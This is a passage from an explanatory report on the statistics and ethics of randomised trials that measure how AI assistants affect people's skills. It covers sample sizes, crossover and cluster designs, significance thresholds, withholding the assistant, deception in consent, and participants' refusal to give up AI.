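| Availability effect in a crossover | 2(1 − ρ) | 0.8 | 157 |
| Carryover in the same crossover | 8(1 + ρ) | 12.8 | 2,512 |
| Dependence: four separate groups | 16 | 16 | 3,140 |
| Dependence: two practice groups, everyone tested with and without AI | 8(1 − ρ) | 3.2 | 628 |

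In the first row, each group has N/2 people, so the variance of its average is 1 ÷ (N/2) = 2/N. The variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum of their variances, 4/N.

An opening test reduces the number of participants needed because it predicts part of the final score. If the two scores have correlation ρ, adjusting for the opening score removes a fraction ρ² of the variation in final scores, which is 36% when ρ is 0.6. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of exercises for shoulder pain in which this adjustment cut the number needed from 45 people per group to 34. Subtracting the opening score from the final one reduces the number less, and if ρ is below 0.5 it requires more people than ignoring the opening test.

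Assuming a correlation of 0.6 between baseline and later scores may be optimistic. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower values when more time passed between measurements. Those scores came from questionnaires about patients' health, so researchers studying a skill should estimate the correlation in a pilot with their own test.

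### Why a crossover is cheap for current help and costly for lasting effects

A crossover trial needs fewer people for two reasons, as Li and colleagues explain. Everyone supplies a score in both conditions, which halves the number needed from 785 to about 392. Comparing people with themselves also removes the variation due to general ability. If the correlation between each person's two scores is 0.6, the trial needs 40% of 392, or 157 people. *The ARUTIS Study (Anglia Ruskin University Trial of the Intuitive System)*, the plan for a crossover trial of tinted lenses, uses an equivalent formula.

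Testing each person both with and without AI reduces the sample needed to detect an availability effect, but not a lasting effect. Nobody can learn a skill for the first time both with AI and without it, so researchers have to compare different people. In a crossover, they estimate carryover by comparing the sums of people's two scores. If each score has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ = 0.6, the difference between a person's scores has a variance of 2(1 − ρ) = 0.8, while the sum has a variance of 2(1 + ρ) = 3.2, four times as large. Comparing one half of the participants with the other, instead of averaging a difference over everyone, multiplies the variance by another four. Detecting carryover therefore takes 16 times as many people as detecting an equally large availability effect.

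In practice the gap is often wider, because an assistant's current help tends to be much larger than its lasting effect. Suppose scores in the spreadsheet trial had a standard deviation of 20 points. The crossover estimate of the AI's help was 21 points, and a few dozen people would be ample to detect an effect that large. (The formula gives fewer than ten, but it is unreliable for such small samples.) The carryover estimate was −2 points, or 0.1 standard deviations, which would take about 10,000 people to detect. A trial that gave the two practice groups the same unaided test could detect the real difference of 7 points with 257 people.

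Most crossover trials are far too small to give useful information about carryover. Mills, Chan and colleagues (2009), in *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials*, reviewed 116 published crossover trials and found a median of 15 participants. With 15 participants and a within-person correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial has 80% power to detect a treatment effect only if it is at least 0.65 standard deviations, and carryover would have to reach 2.6 standard deviations for the same power.

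Researchers do not always plan crossover trials well or make use of the smaller samples they allow. Of the 83 crossover eye trials that Li and colleagues examined, only 45 reported calculating the sample size in advance. In 60, the researchers presented the results as if they came from separate groups of patients, which hides the comparison within each person.

### The price of measuring dependence

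Dependence is measured as a difference between two differences, so its variance is the sum of the variances of four group averages. If individual scores have variance 1 and each group has N/4 people, the total is 4 × 4/N = 16/N, four times the variance of a comparison between two groups of N/2.

This assumes that dependence is as large as the effect in the simple comparison, but it will often be smaller. Dependence is an interaction between practice and current help, and *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, considers an interaction half the size of the main effect. Halving the effect multiplies the required sample size by another factor of four, which brings the total to 16. In the spreadsheet trial, the average availability effect was 19.5 points and dependence was 9, a little less than half. Detecting dependence would therefore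 take about 19 times as many people as detecting the average availability effect in the same four groups.

A trial with 80% power for the main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half as large. The blog post recommends accepting that interaction estimates will be uncertain rather than searching for statistically significant interactions.

To test for dependence, researchers have to compare directly how much the assistant helps people who practised with AI and how much it helps people who practised unaided. Finding a significant effect only in the group that practised with AI does not establish dependence, because the two effects might be 10 and 9 points, one just over the significance threshold and the other just under it. The blog Data Colada lists inferring a difference from separate tests among the reasons why small studies so often report interactions.

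Dependence is easier to detect when it is large compared with the average help. If an assistant added 20 points for people who had practised with it and nothing for anyone else, the average help would be 10 points and the dependence 20. A trial large enough to detect the average help could then detect the dependence too. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* gives the same two-to-one ratio for drug trials, but warns that trials are rarely large enough to test interactions.

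Switching the assistant on and off between questions tests everyone both with and without AI. This reduces the required sample from 3,140 people to 628, provided that help with one question does not affect the next. The reduction is smaller if assisted and unaided scores are weakly correlated, which is likely when a strong assistant brings everyone to about the same level. With a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 1,256 people.

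### Showing that two groups are equivalent

A trial that aims to show that AI practice leaves unaided skill about the same needs its own calculation. If researchers set a margin of 0.2 and the true difference is zero,

N = 4 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 857

The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate and must fit inside the margins. It can cross either margin, so researchers split the 20% risk of failure into 10% at each end, which gives the z-value of 1.282. Adjusting for a baseline test that has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome would cut the required sample size to about 550.

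The calculation is optimistic because it assumes no true difference between the groups. If AI users were really 0.1 standard deviations behind, which is still inside the margin, the trial would need almost 2,500 people. Halving the margin to 0.1 would quadruple the required sample from 857 to more than 3,400, even with no true difference.

The two groups that finished the circle game unaided had about 93 players in total, much too few for this purpose. With groups that size, a 90% confidence interval extends about 0.34 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so it could not fit inside margins of 0.2 standard deviations whatever the result.

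### Dropout, shared classes and test questions

All these totals count only people who finish. If a trial needs 393 people per group at a delayed test and expects 80% to return, Trattner's rule is to recruit 393 ÷ 0.8, or 492 per group. This yields about 393 on average, so researchers who need at least that many should recruit more. Retention varies widely between trials. It was about 97% in the Middlebury trial and 71% in the Brazilian one.

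Dropout is especially damaging in a crossover trial, because a person who misses one period cannot provide a comparison. *The ARUTIS Study (Anglia Ruskin University Trial of the Intuitive System)* had a calculated sample size of 88 people and planned to recruit 120. Recruiting extra people restores power, but it does not remove the bias if struggling participants are more likely to leave.

Trials in schools and workplaces often need more people because they assign whole classes or teams. Students with the same teacher tend to have similar results, so 25 students in one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. Researchers multiply the sample size by

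1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people per class and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike classmates' scores are. With 25 students per class and an ICC of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4. The 785 students become about 2,670, in 107 classes. Adding more classes helps far more than adding students to the same classes.

Teachers can switch conditions between years while each student stays in one. One teacher might use an AI tutor with this year's class and not with next year's, while another does the reverse. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for such designs, which subtracts m × η from the multiplier, where η is the correlation between the scores of two students who have the same teacher in different years. If η is 0.08, the multiplier falls from 3.4 to 1.4, and the trial needs about 1,100 students. The unaided exam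 can measure a lasting effect without carryover from a student's earlier condition, although the teacher's habits may still carry over from one year to the next.

A trial also needs enough questions. AI practice may help people with some questions and hinder them with others, and a short test may contain an unlucky selection. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of τ, and everyone answers the same k questions,

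Standard error = √(4/N + τ²/k)

Suppose the average effect and τ, the standard deviation of the effect across questions, are both 0.2. With 785 people and five questions, power is only 42% instead of 80%. Even an unlimited number of people would raise it only to 61%, because adding people does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. With 785 people and 40 questions, power is 73%. This loss of power matters whenever researchers want to draw conclusions about a skill and not just about the questions they chose.

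Noise in a short test also increases the number of people needed. If half the variation in scores is noise, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in skill shows up as only 0.14 in scores, and the trial needs twice as many people. A larger sample can compensate for noise, but even thousands more participants would not have made the five questions at BCG, or the three problems in the second fractions experiment, cover more of the skill.

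Because people and questions both vary, Trattner recommends simulating the planned trial many times, including dropout and the intended analysis. Researchers should count separately how often the simulated trials detect a difference, equivalence and an interaction. If they cannot recruit enough people for every comparison, they can drop some comparisons, or present the study as an estimate and acknowledge its uncertainty.

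### What small trials can detect

The table gives existing studies' approximate power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, calculated with the same formulas for a simple comparison of two groups without adjustment for an opening test.

| Comparison | People | Power | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' quiz (Shen and Tamkin) | 52 | 11% | 0.54 |
| Circle game, after AI or no AI (Karny and colleagues) | about 93 | 16% | 0.41 |
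| Reading test (Liu and colleagues, third experiment) | 168 | 25% | 0.30 |
| Fractions test (Liu and colleagues, second experiment) | 585 | 68% | 0.16 |
| Cover letters, AI or unaided practice (Lira and colleagues) | about 1,490 | 97% | 0.10 |

The last row assumes that the three groups in the cover letter experiment were equal in size.

A trial of 52 people has a standard error of about 0.28. If the true effect is 0.2, the estimate has to be almost three times the true effect to count as significant. Significant estimates in the right direction would average about 0.68, more than three times the true effect, and about one significant result in 30 would point the wrong way. Readers who see only the significant trials will therefore think effects are much larger than they are, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

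The difference on the programming quiz was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. If the true effect is that large, the trial had about 76% power to detect it. But a modest effect could have produced the same result by chance, and 52 people are too few to tell which happened. In the fractions experiments, the effect was smaller in the larger second experiment, which is the usual pattern, although the faulty exclusions in the first may also explain the drop.

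### A stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about what AI does to people, instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The guidelines relax this threshold for direct replications and for trials that have more than 1,000 people per group and are preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans in advance.

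The reasoning is that AI evaluation is a young field in which early results can set precedents and influence decisions on whether to release a system. Researchers also have many choices of model, prompt, outcome and analysis, so those who look hard enough for a p-value below 0.05 will often find one. The guidelines cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when researchers collect new data, and that repeat studies typically find effects less than half the original size.

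An invented example shows what the threshold can do. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects of AI, of which 100 are real.

| Power | Threshold | Real effects found | False alarms | False share of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 80% | 0.005 | 80 | about 5 | about 5% |
| 11% | 0.05 | 11 | 45 | 80% |

The stricter threshold matters less if most of the effects that researchers test are real. That is probably true of the help people get while using an assistant, but the evidence on lasting effects is too mixed to assume it.

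The lower threshold requires about 70% more people. The formula's 1.96 becomes 2.81, so the unaided comparison needs 1,332 people instead of 785, and testing for dependence across four groups needs 5,326 instead of 3,140. If researchers keep their samples small, the lower threshold makes the winner's curse worse. In a trial of 52 people, an estimate would have to reach 0.78 standard deviations to pass, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the true effect were 0.2.

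The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when nobody knows what to expect. They call this conservative, but it would make trials too small if lasting effects are closer to 0.2. At the stricter threshold, detecting an effect of 0.4 takes 333 people and detecting 0.3 takes 592, and trials of those sizes would have only about 16% and 35% power to detect an effect of 0.2. The guidelines also suggest that interactions need about four times the sample of main effects. This is correct when the two effects are the same size, but researchers often expect smaller interactions, which need even larger samples.

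A rigid threshold could also lead people to ignore early signs of harm. If an AI tool were making doctors miss more growths, a hospital would want to know before the p-value fell below 0.005. Under the guidelines, researchers should report exact p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals, and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not, which partly addresses this problem. The cover letter result easily passes the threshold. By rough calculation, p is about 0.01 for the programming quiz and 0.02 for the second fractions experiment, so neither passes, but both are good reasons to run a larger trial.

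### Description instead of testing

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person laboratory pilot at Los Alamos, reject this approach for uplift studies. They argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense" because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is hard to measure. They think regulators and designers do not yet need a single yes-or-no answer, so researchers should record in detail where people go wrong and how the AI changes what they do. A laboratory study can also take months, which is too long to repeat it for every new model.

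Their observations do show things that a success rate would miss. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The text version used in the main study did not seem to have this problem, but some people found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work. Observations like these can suggest why an assistant fails and where a developer might add a safeguard, such as refusing to explain how to operate certain machines.

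The pilot is much weaker evidence of how much the AI helped. At the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. The approximate 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 16 percentage points worse with AI to 73 points better. The gap narrowed after second attempts, and the final chemical test confirmed success for three people with AI and two without. With groups of five, no result could have met the 0.005 threshold, because even if everyone with AI had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the standard exact test would have given p = 0.008.

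Differences between people are a reason to use larger random samples rather than to give up comparing groups. With only five people in each group, one unusually skilled volunteer can change the result, and researchers cannot tell from detailed notes how that volunteer would have done in the other group. Still, if a laboratory can afford only ten people, careful description will teach researchers more than a test that is almost certain to be inconclusive.

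Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that larger studies are better, and suggest that several institutions could run them together. Their rule of thumb is that the number of people with AI should be about one divided by the chance that a malicious user would give up after a failed attempt. For a very persistent user with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which they say is enough to detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is not the same as the chance of succeeding. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would include at least one success only 63% of the time, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. A 95% chance of seeing one would take about 300 people, and the study would still need a control group to show whether the AI was responsible.

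The two approaches are compatible, and under the guidelines, researchers should collect screen recordings, chat logs and interviews alongside test scores. An accounting firm could start by taking the assistant away from 20 people and watching them work. If most of their errors came from hurried answers instead of forgotten methods, a trial with several hundred people could then test whether a reward for accuracy closes the gap.

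## Ethics of taking the assistant away

Taking an assistant away from 20 accountants makes their work harder, and some of their extra mistakes may reach clients. Doctors who withdraw a drug for research place a similar burden on patients, and they have rules about when this is acceptable. Those rules are a good starting point for AI trials, but they are mainly meant to protect the patients in a trial. An AI trial can also harm people outside it, and sometimes those who keep the assistant are most at risk.

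### When doctors may withhold a treatment

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), an international statement of ethical principles for medical research, requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. If no proven treatment exists, they may use a placebo or no treatment. If one does exist, they may still do so for compelling scientific reasons, but only if patients who don't receive the best proven treatment face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm as a result.

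Under similar guidance from the FDA, researchers should not normally use a placebo when an available treatment prevents death or permanent injury. If patients risk only discomfort, researchers may ask them to go without treatment, provided nobody pressures them and they understand the alternatives and the consequences of delay. A short placebo trial might be acceptable for people with mildly raised blood pressure, but a long one, or one in sicker patients, probably would not be.

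Withdrawal trials limit the harm by keeping the untreated period short. The FDA describes one with 55 people who had taken sodium oxybate for 7 to 44 months to treat cataplexy, which causes sudden muscle weakness. Researchers switched 29 of them to a placebo for two weeks. Those patients had started with a median of 4 attacks every two weeks, and the median increase was 21. The 26 who stayed on the drug had a median increase of zero. The two-week trial gave a clear answer but still harmed the patients on the placebo.

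Researchers also plan for rescue treatment, putting patients back on an effective drug if they worsen past an agreed limit. They can count the need for rescue as a trial outcome. *Study design, rationale, and baseline characteristics of ATTAIN-HYPERTENSION* describes a blood pressure trial with a 12-week withdrawal period that researchers can shorten for patients who need rescue.

Getting back to normal can take longer than the withdrawal period. In *Safety and Efficacy of Long‐Term Deutetrabenazine Use in Children and Adolescents*, young people with Tourette syndrome who had spent two weeks on a placebo took about three more weeks to build up to their usual dose. An AI assistant can be restored immediately, so an accounting firm could return it to anyone whose error rate passed an agreed limit and record how long each person had managed without it. Researchers should still analyse those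 people in their original group.

A stopping rule ends the whole trial. *Long-acting injectable paliperidone palmitate versus oral paliperidone extended release* (Markowitz, Fu and colleagues, 2013) compares two withdrawal trials of a schizophrenia drug, one using tablets and the other monthly injections. In this analysis, 51% of patients relapsed after coming off the tablets and 47% after coming off the injections, compared with 22% and 17% of those who continued. Researchers stopped both trials early because planned checks of the data had shown a clear benefit. A relapse could mean a hospital admission or self-injury, so stopping spared some patients serious harm. But half the patients taking the tablets had spent 45 days or less in the randomised phase, which is too short to show much about long-term treatment.

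Stopping early would be a bigger problem in a trial of skill, because people may work badly in their first week without an assistant and recover by the third. A rule that ended the trial at the first significant drop in scores could end it before they had adjusted. It would be better to base the rule on damage, such as the number of serious errors that reach clients. Researchers who check the results repeatedly also need a stricter threshold for each check, because five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

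### Equipoise when the help is obvious

Random assignment seems unfair if researchers already know which group will do better. They usually justify it by equipoise, which the ethicist Benjamin Freedman defined in 1987 as genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026) explains that under equipoise, researchers don't knowingly give any patient a worse treatment for the sake of research. The uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group because, as *Evidence-based uncertainty* points out, individual doctors are rarely neutral.

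In many jobs, hardly any experts doubt that an AI assistant helps while people are using it, so a trial that took it away only to confirm this would be hard to justify. But Heynemann and colleagues describe the philosopher Fred Gifford's distinction between asking which treatment produces a particular outcome more often and asking which is better for patients overall. Accountants without an assistant may work more slowly this month but catch more errors next year because of the practice. The evidence on such lasting effects is mixed, so a trial can satisfy equipoise about them even when everybody knows which group will score higher during practice.

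Wide use of an AI assistant does not by itself make it unethical to take the assistant away in a trial. *Uses of equipoise in discussions of the ethics of randomized controlled trials*, a study of debates about COVID-19 treatments, notes that equipoise supports testing even a routine treatment if there is little evidence that it works.

The ethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject equipoise as a requirement. They argue that it confuses research with medical care, because researchers do not owe participants the best available treatment the way doctors owe it to patients. Their argument is convincing for an online experiment in which adults are paid to solve fractions for a few minutes, because consent and low risk protect them well enough. It is less convincing in a school, because teachers owe their pupils a good education even during a trial.

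Even with equipoise, a trial may be wrong for a particular person. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* calls equipoise necessary but not sufficient, since a doctor also has a duty of care to each patient. Similarly, a pupil with severe dyslexia may be unable to read the questions without an AI tool. Uncertainty about what is best for the average pupil does not justify taking the tool away from a pupil who needs it.

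### Losing a tool that work depends on

Salespeople on commission could lose income during a month without an assistant, and students could get lower marks. Researchers can prevent most of this by keeping test scores out of grades and appraisals, and by paying people at least what they usually earn. They can also promise the control group access to the assistant after the final test. The World Medical Association expects researchers to arrange in advance for participants to receive a treatment after the trial if they still need it and the trial has found it beneficial and reasonably safe. If the assistant turns out to weaken people's skills, however, giving it to the control group is poor compensation, and researchers should explain the result before offering it.

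Employees and students may also find it hard to say no. The Declaration says that when a possible participant depends on the researcher, somebody independent should ask for consent. So in a workplace or school, managers and teachers should not be the ones who ask, and preferably should not know who refused.

Patients and clients are in a weaker position because they usually have not consented to the trial. For example, a natural follow-up to the Polish colonoscopy findings would take AI away from doctors who are used to it and count the growths they miss, and patients would suffer the consequences of those misses.

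Researchers can avoid this with retrospective tasks, which use old cases whose answers they already know. Doctors could look for growths in recorded examinations, and accountants could check last year's books. When suitable records don't exist, researchers can use simulated cases. These tasks are less realistic than real work. A recording shows only where another doctor pointed the camera, so it tests whether people notice a growth but not whether they search the whole bowel. People may also concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

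If the trial must test doctors on real patients, the AI could run silently and show its findings after the doctor has finished examining each section. Researchers would learn what the doctor found alone, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. The examination would take longer, and some doctors might search less carefully because they knew the AI would check. But the risk to patients would be much smaller than if the AI were off.

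### When having the assistant does the harm

In the school mathematics trial, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the later exam. They needed make-up lessons without AI on the material they had failed to learn, because giving them back the chatbot would not have repaired that gap. Researchers should budget for such lessons before the trial and offer them to whichever group learns less, even if that is the control group.

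Make-up lessons before the final test would erase the difference that researchers want to measure, but lessons after it may come too late to help students with a real exam. One compromise is to test everyone soon after practice, then give a random half of each group the lessons immediately and the other half after a delayed test. No important exam should fall during that delay. This design would also show how easily students can catch up.

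Some skills, such as making a biological weapon, are dangerous to teach at all, because a washout period cannot remove them. The usual safeguards increase the risk, because giving the control group access later would train more people, and a debriefing that explained participants' mistakes would complete their training. Participants who work without the AI can also pose a risk. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, five of the nine people who completed the core tasks had worked without it.

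The main safeguard is to replace the dangerous task with a harmless one, such as a procedure that requires similar laboratory techniques but uses a safe microbe. A substitute that more closely resembles the dangerous task provides more information about the danger, but it also teaches more of the dangerous skill.

Researchers could also teach each step to different people, so that nobody learns the whole sequence. But this makes the overall risk hard to estimate. Suppose a procedure has five steps and 60% of people succeed at each. If success at one step is unrelated to success at the others, the share who could complete all five is

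0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, or 8%

If the same people succeed at every step, 60% would complete the whole procedure. Researchers who never let anyone attempt it cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. For a truly dangerous skill, that uncertainty is worth accepting. Researchers can use harmless procedures to study how long laboratory skills last.

### Removal without warning

People who know they are about to lose an assistant may save its answers, take notes or start practising alone. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their fractions experiments by removing the assistant without warning. But people cannot properly consent to something they don't know about, and some might have refused to take part if they had known about the removal.

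A partial solution is to ask people to agree in advance to a surprise. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* calls this "authorized deception", which means that researchers tell people before they sign up that the study description will be misleading in some respects. One team testing a stimulant drug told participants that some of the information they received might be inaccurate. The article considers even this warning too weak, though a step in the right direction. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes a fuller model consent form by Dave Wendler and Franklin Miller. The form says that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed or omitted parts of the study, that an independent ethics panel has confirmed that the form accurately states the major risks and benefits, and that the researchers will explain everything at the end.

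An AI trial seldom needs to lie to participants. The consent form could say: "You will have an AI assistant for some of the work. We may switch it off without notice, for up to an hour." This is true and withholds only the timing. Promising the assistant throughout would be a lie, and it is hard to see what a researcher would gain that could justify it.

*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises three objections to such advance consent. Participants may try to guess what the researchers are hiding, which could change how they behave. They may become anxious. They may also have personal reasons to object, which researchers cannot discover without revealing the secret.

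The first objection has some force, because people who expect an interruption may rely on the assistant less. If everyone gets the same form, the groups remain comparable, but the result applies to people who know the assistant might disappear, which is realistic for a tool that has outages. Anxiety is a greater concern for depressed patients than for adults doing puzzles, though students may worry if they think their marks are at stake. Researchers can address many personal objections by stating the longest possible interruption in the form and promising that it won't affect anyone's pay or grades. In live work where a sudden loss could endanger someone, they should give a warning even if it affects the results.

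Researchers should debrief participants quickly. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, an experiment that secretly used actors to study how bystanders respond to signs of sexual assault, recommends revealing a deception as soon as possible and letting participants withdraw even then. In an AI trial, researchers can explain the removal right after the first unaided test, because knowing about it can no longer affect how people practised. They can announce any later tests in advance. Participants who did badly have the most reason to withdraw their data, so researchers should report how many withdrew from each group.

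### People who refuse to give up AI

An ethical trial can still fail because too few people will join. *Tapered discontinuation vs. maintenance therapy of antipsychotic medication* (Stürup, Hjorthøj and colleagues, 2022) describes a Danish trial that planned to recruit 250 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder but enrolled only 29 in 20 months. Patients and doctors had their own preferences and did not want treatment assigned at random. Of the 15 patients assigned to stay on their drug, only four kept taking the same dose.

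Those patients often wanted to stop their treatment, whereas programmers want to keep using AI. In August 2025 METR began its second productivity experiment, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. A growing share of the developers it approached did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first study said "I really like using AI!" to explain why they were torn about returning.

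Developers who joined METR's trial could still avoid working without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common, but it thinks the main reason was that developers expected more from AI.

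Suppose developers have 50 tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and another 50 that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI.

| Tasks submitted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1,500 | 550 | 63% |
| Half of the 20-hour tasks held back | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| All of the 20-hour tasks held back | 500 | 450 | 10% |

Randomisation does not fix this, because developers have already chosen which tasks to submit. The newly recruited developers in METR's experiment took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", partly because of how developers choose tasks and partly because they now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard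 to measure.

Refusal can also distort a study of skill. Ana, Ben and Carla average 45 without AI after their eight weeks, 5 points above their starting average. If Carla refuses to be tested because she knows she will do badly, the other two average 55, an apparent gain of 15 points. But some people refuse because unaided work is tedious, and they might have scored well. The bias is therefore harder to predict in an estimate of AI's lasting effect than in an estimate of its current help.

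METR is considering several changes to its experiments:

| Change | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Refusing to join or to follow the rules | Too short to show slow changes in skill |
| Tasks set by the researchers | Holding back tasks | People can still refuse to join, and the tasks may be unlike their own work |
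| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks | Choosing tasks to suit the AI | More people may refuse, and the trial has less power |

It also plans to use surveys, records of ordinary work and tests of AI agents working alone. These methods do not require anyone to give up AI, but they provide no randomised comparison of people with and without it.

Higher pay is a reasonable way to attract busy professionals, as long as it compensates them for their time and does not tempt them to accept a serious risk. A short withdrawal is also less of a burden, so someone who won't work without AI for a month may still agree to a 30-minute unaided test, which may be enough to measure skill. Researchers should offer this test to people who refuse the full trial, to see whether they differ from those who join.

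A delayed start takes nothing away from participants only if they don't yet have the tool, so it suits trials of a new assistant or a class of beginners. A programmer who already uses AI every day would have to give it up for the length of the delay, say three months.

Giving participants more control may also help. In the repeated-switching trials that Konigorski and colleagues describe, each person can help choose the treatments and outcomes, so the results apply to treatments that people chose for themselves. Like crossover trials, these trials measure an assistant's current help better than they measure what people have learned.

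### The risk of never testing

Despite these costs, taking people's assistants away may be justified, because a treatment that seems to work can do hidden damage. In a heart trial described by the FDA, researchers tested two drugs that suppress extra heartbeats in people who had recently had a heart attack. They randomised only patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 70% on one of the drugs. By that measure, the treatment was working in every one of them, yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Without a comparison group, doctors could have taken the steadier heartbeats as proof of success.

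Assisted scores can also be falsely reassuring. Trattner reports that in the Chinese school panel, Strömberg and colleagues estimated that after students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they did worse on entrance exams in the longer run. Even if AI did not cause the whole decline, a school that looked only at homework scores would have missed it.

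*TAILOR*, the protocol for the Danish schizophrenia trial, addresses the same choice. It accepts that stopping the drug puts patients at higher risk of relapse, but argues that never finding out who could safely stop also seems unethical. For AI, the argument is strongest where people may have to work without it, and much weaker where the tool is as dependable as a calculator. A hospital's network, for example, will fail sooner or later, and its doctors will then treat patients unaided whether or not anyone has tested them. Testing them for an hour on recorded cases without the AI would expose lost skill at no risk to patients and leave time for retraining.
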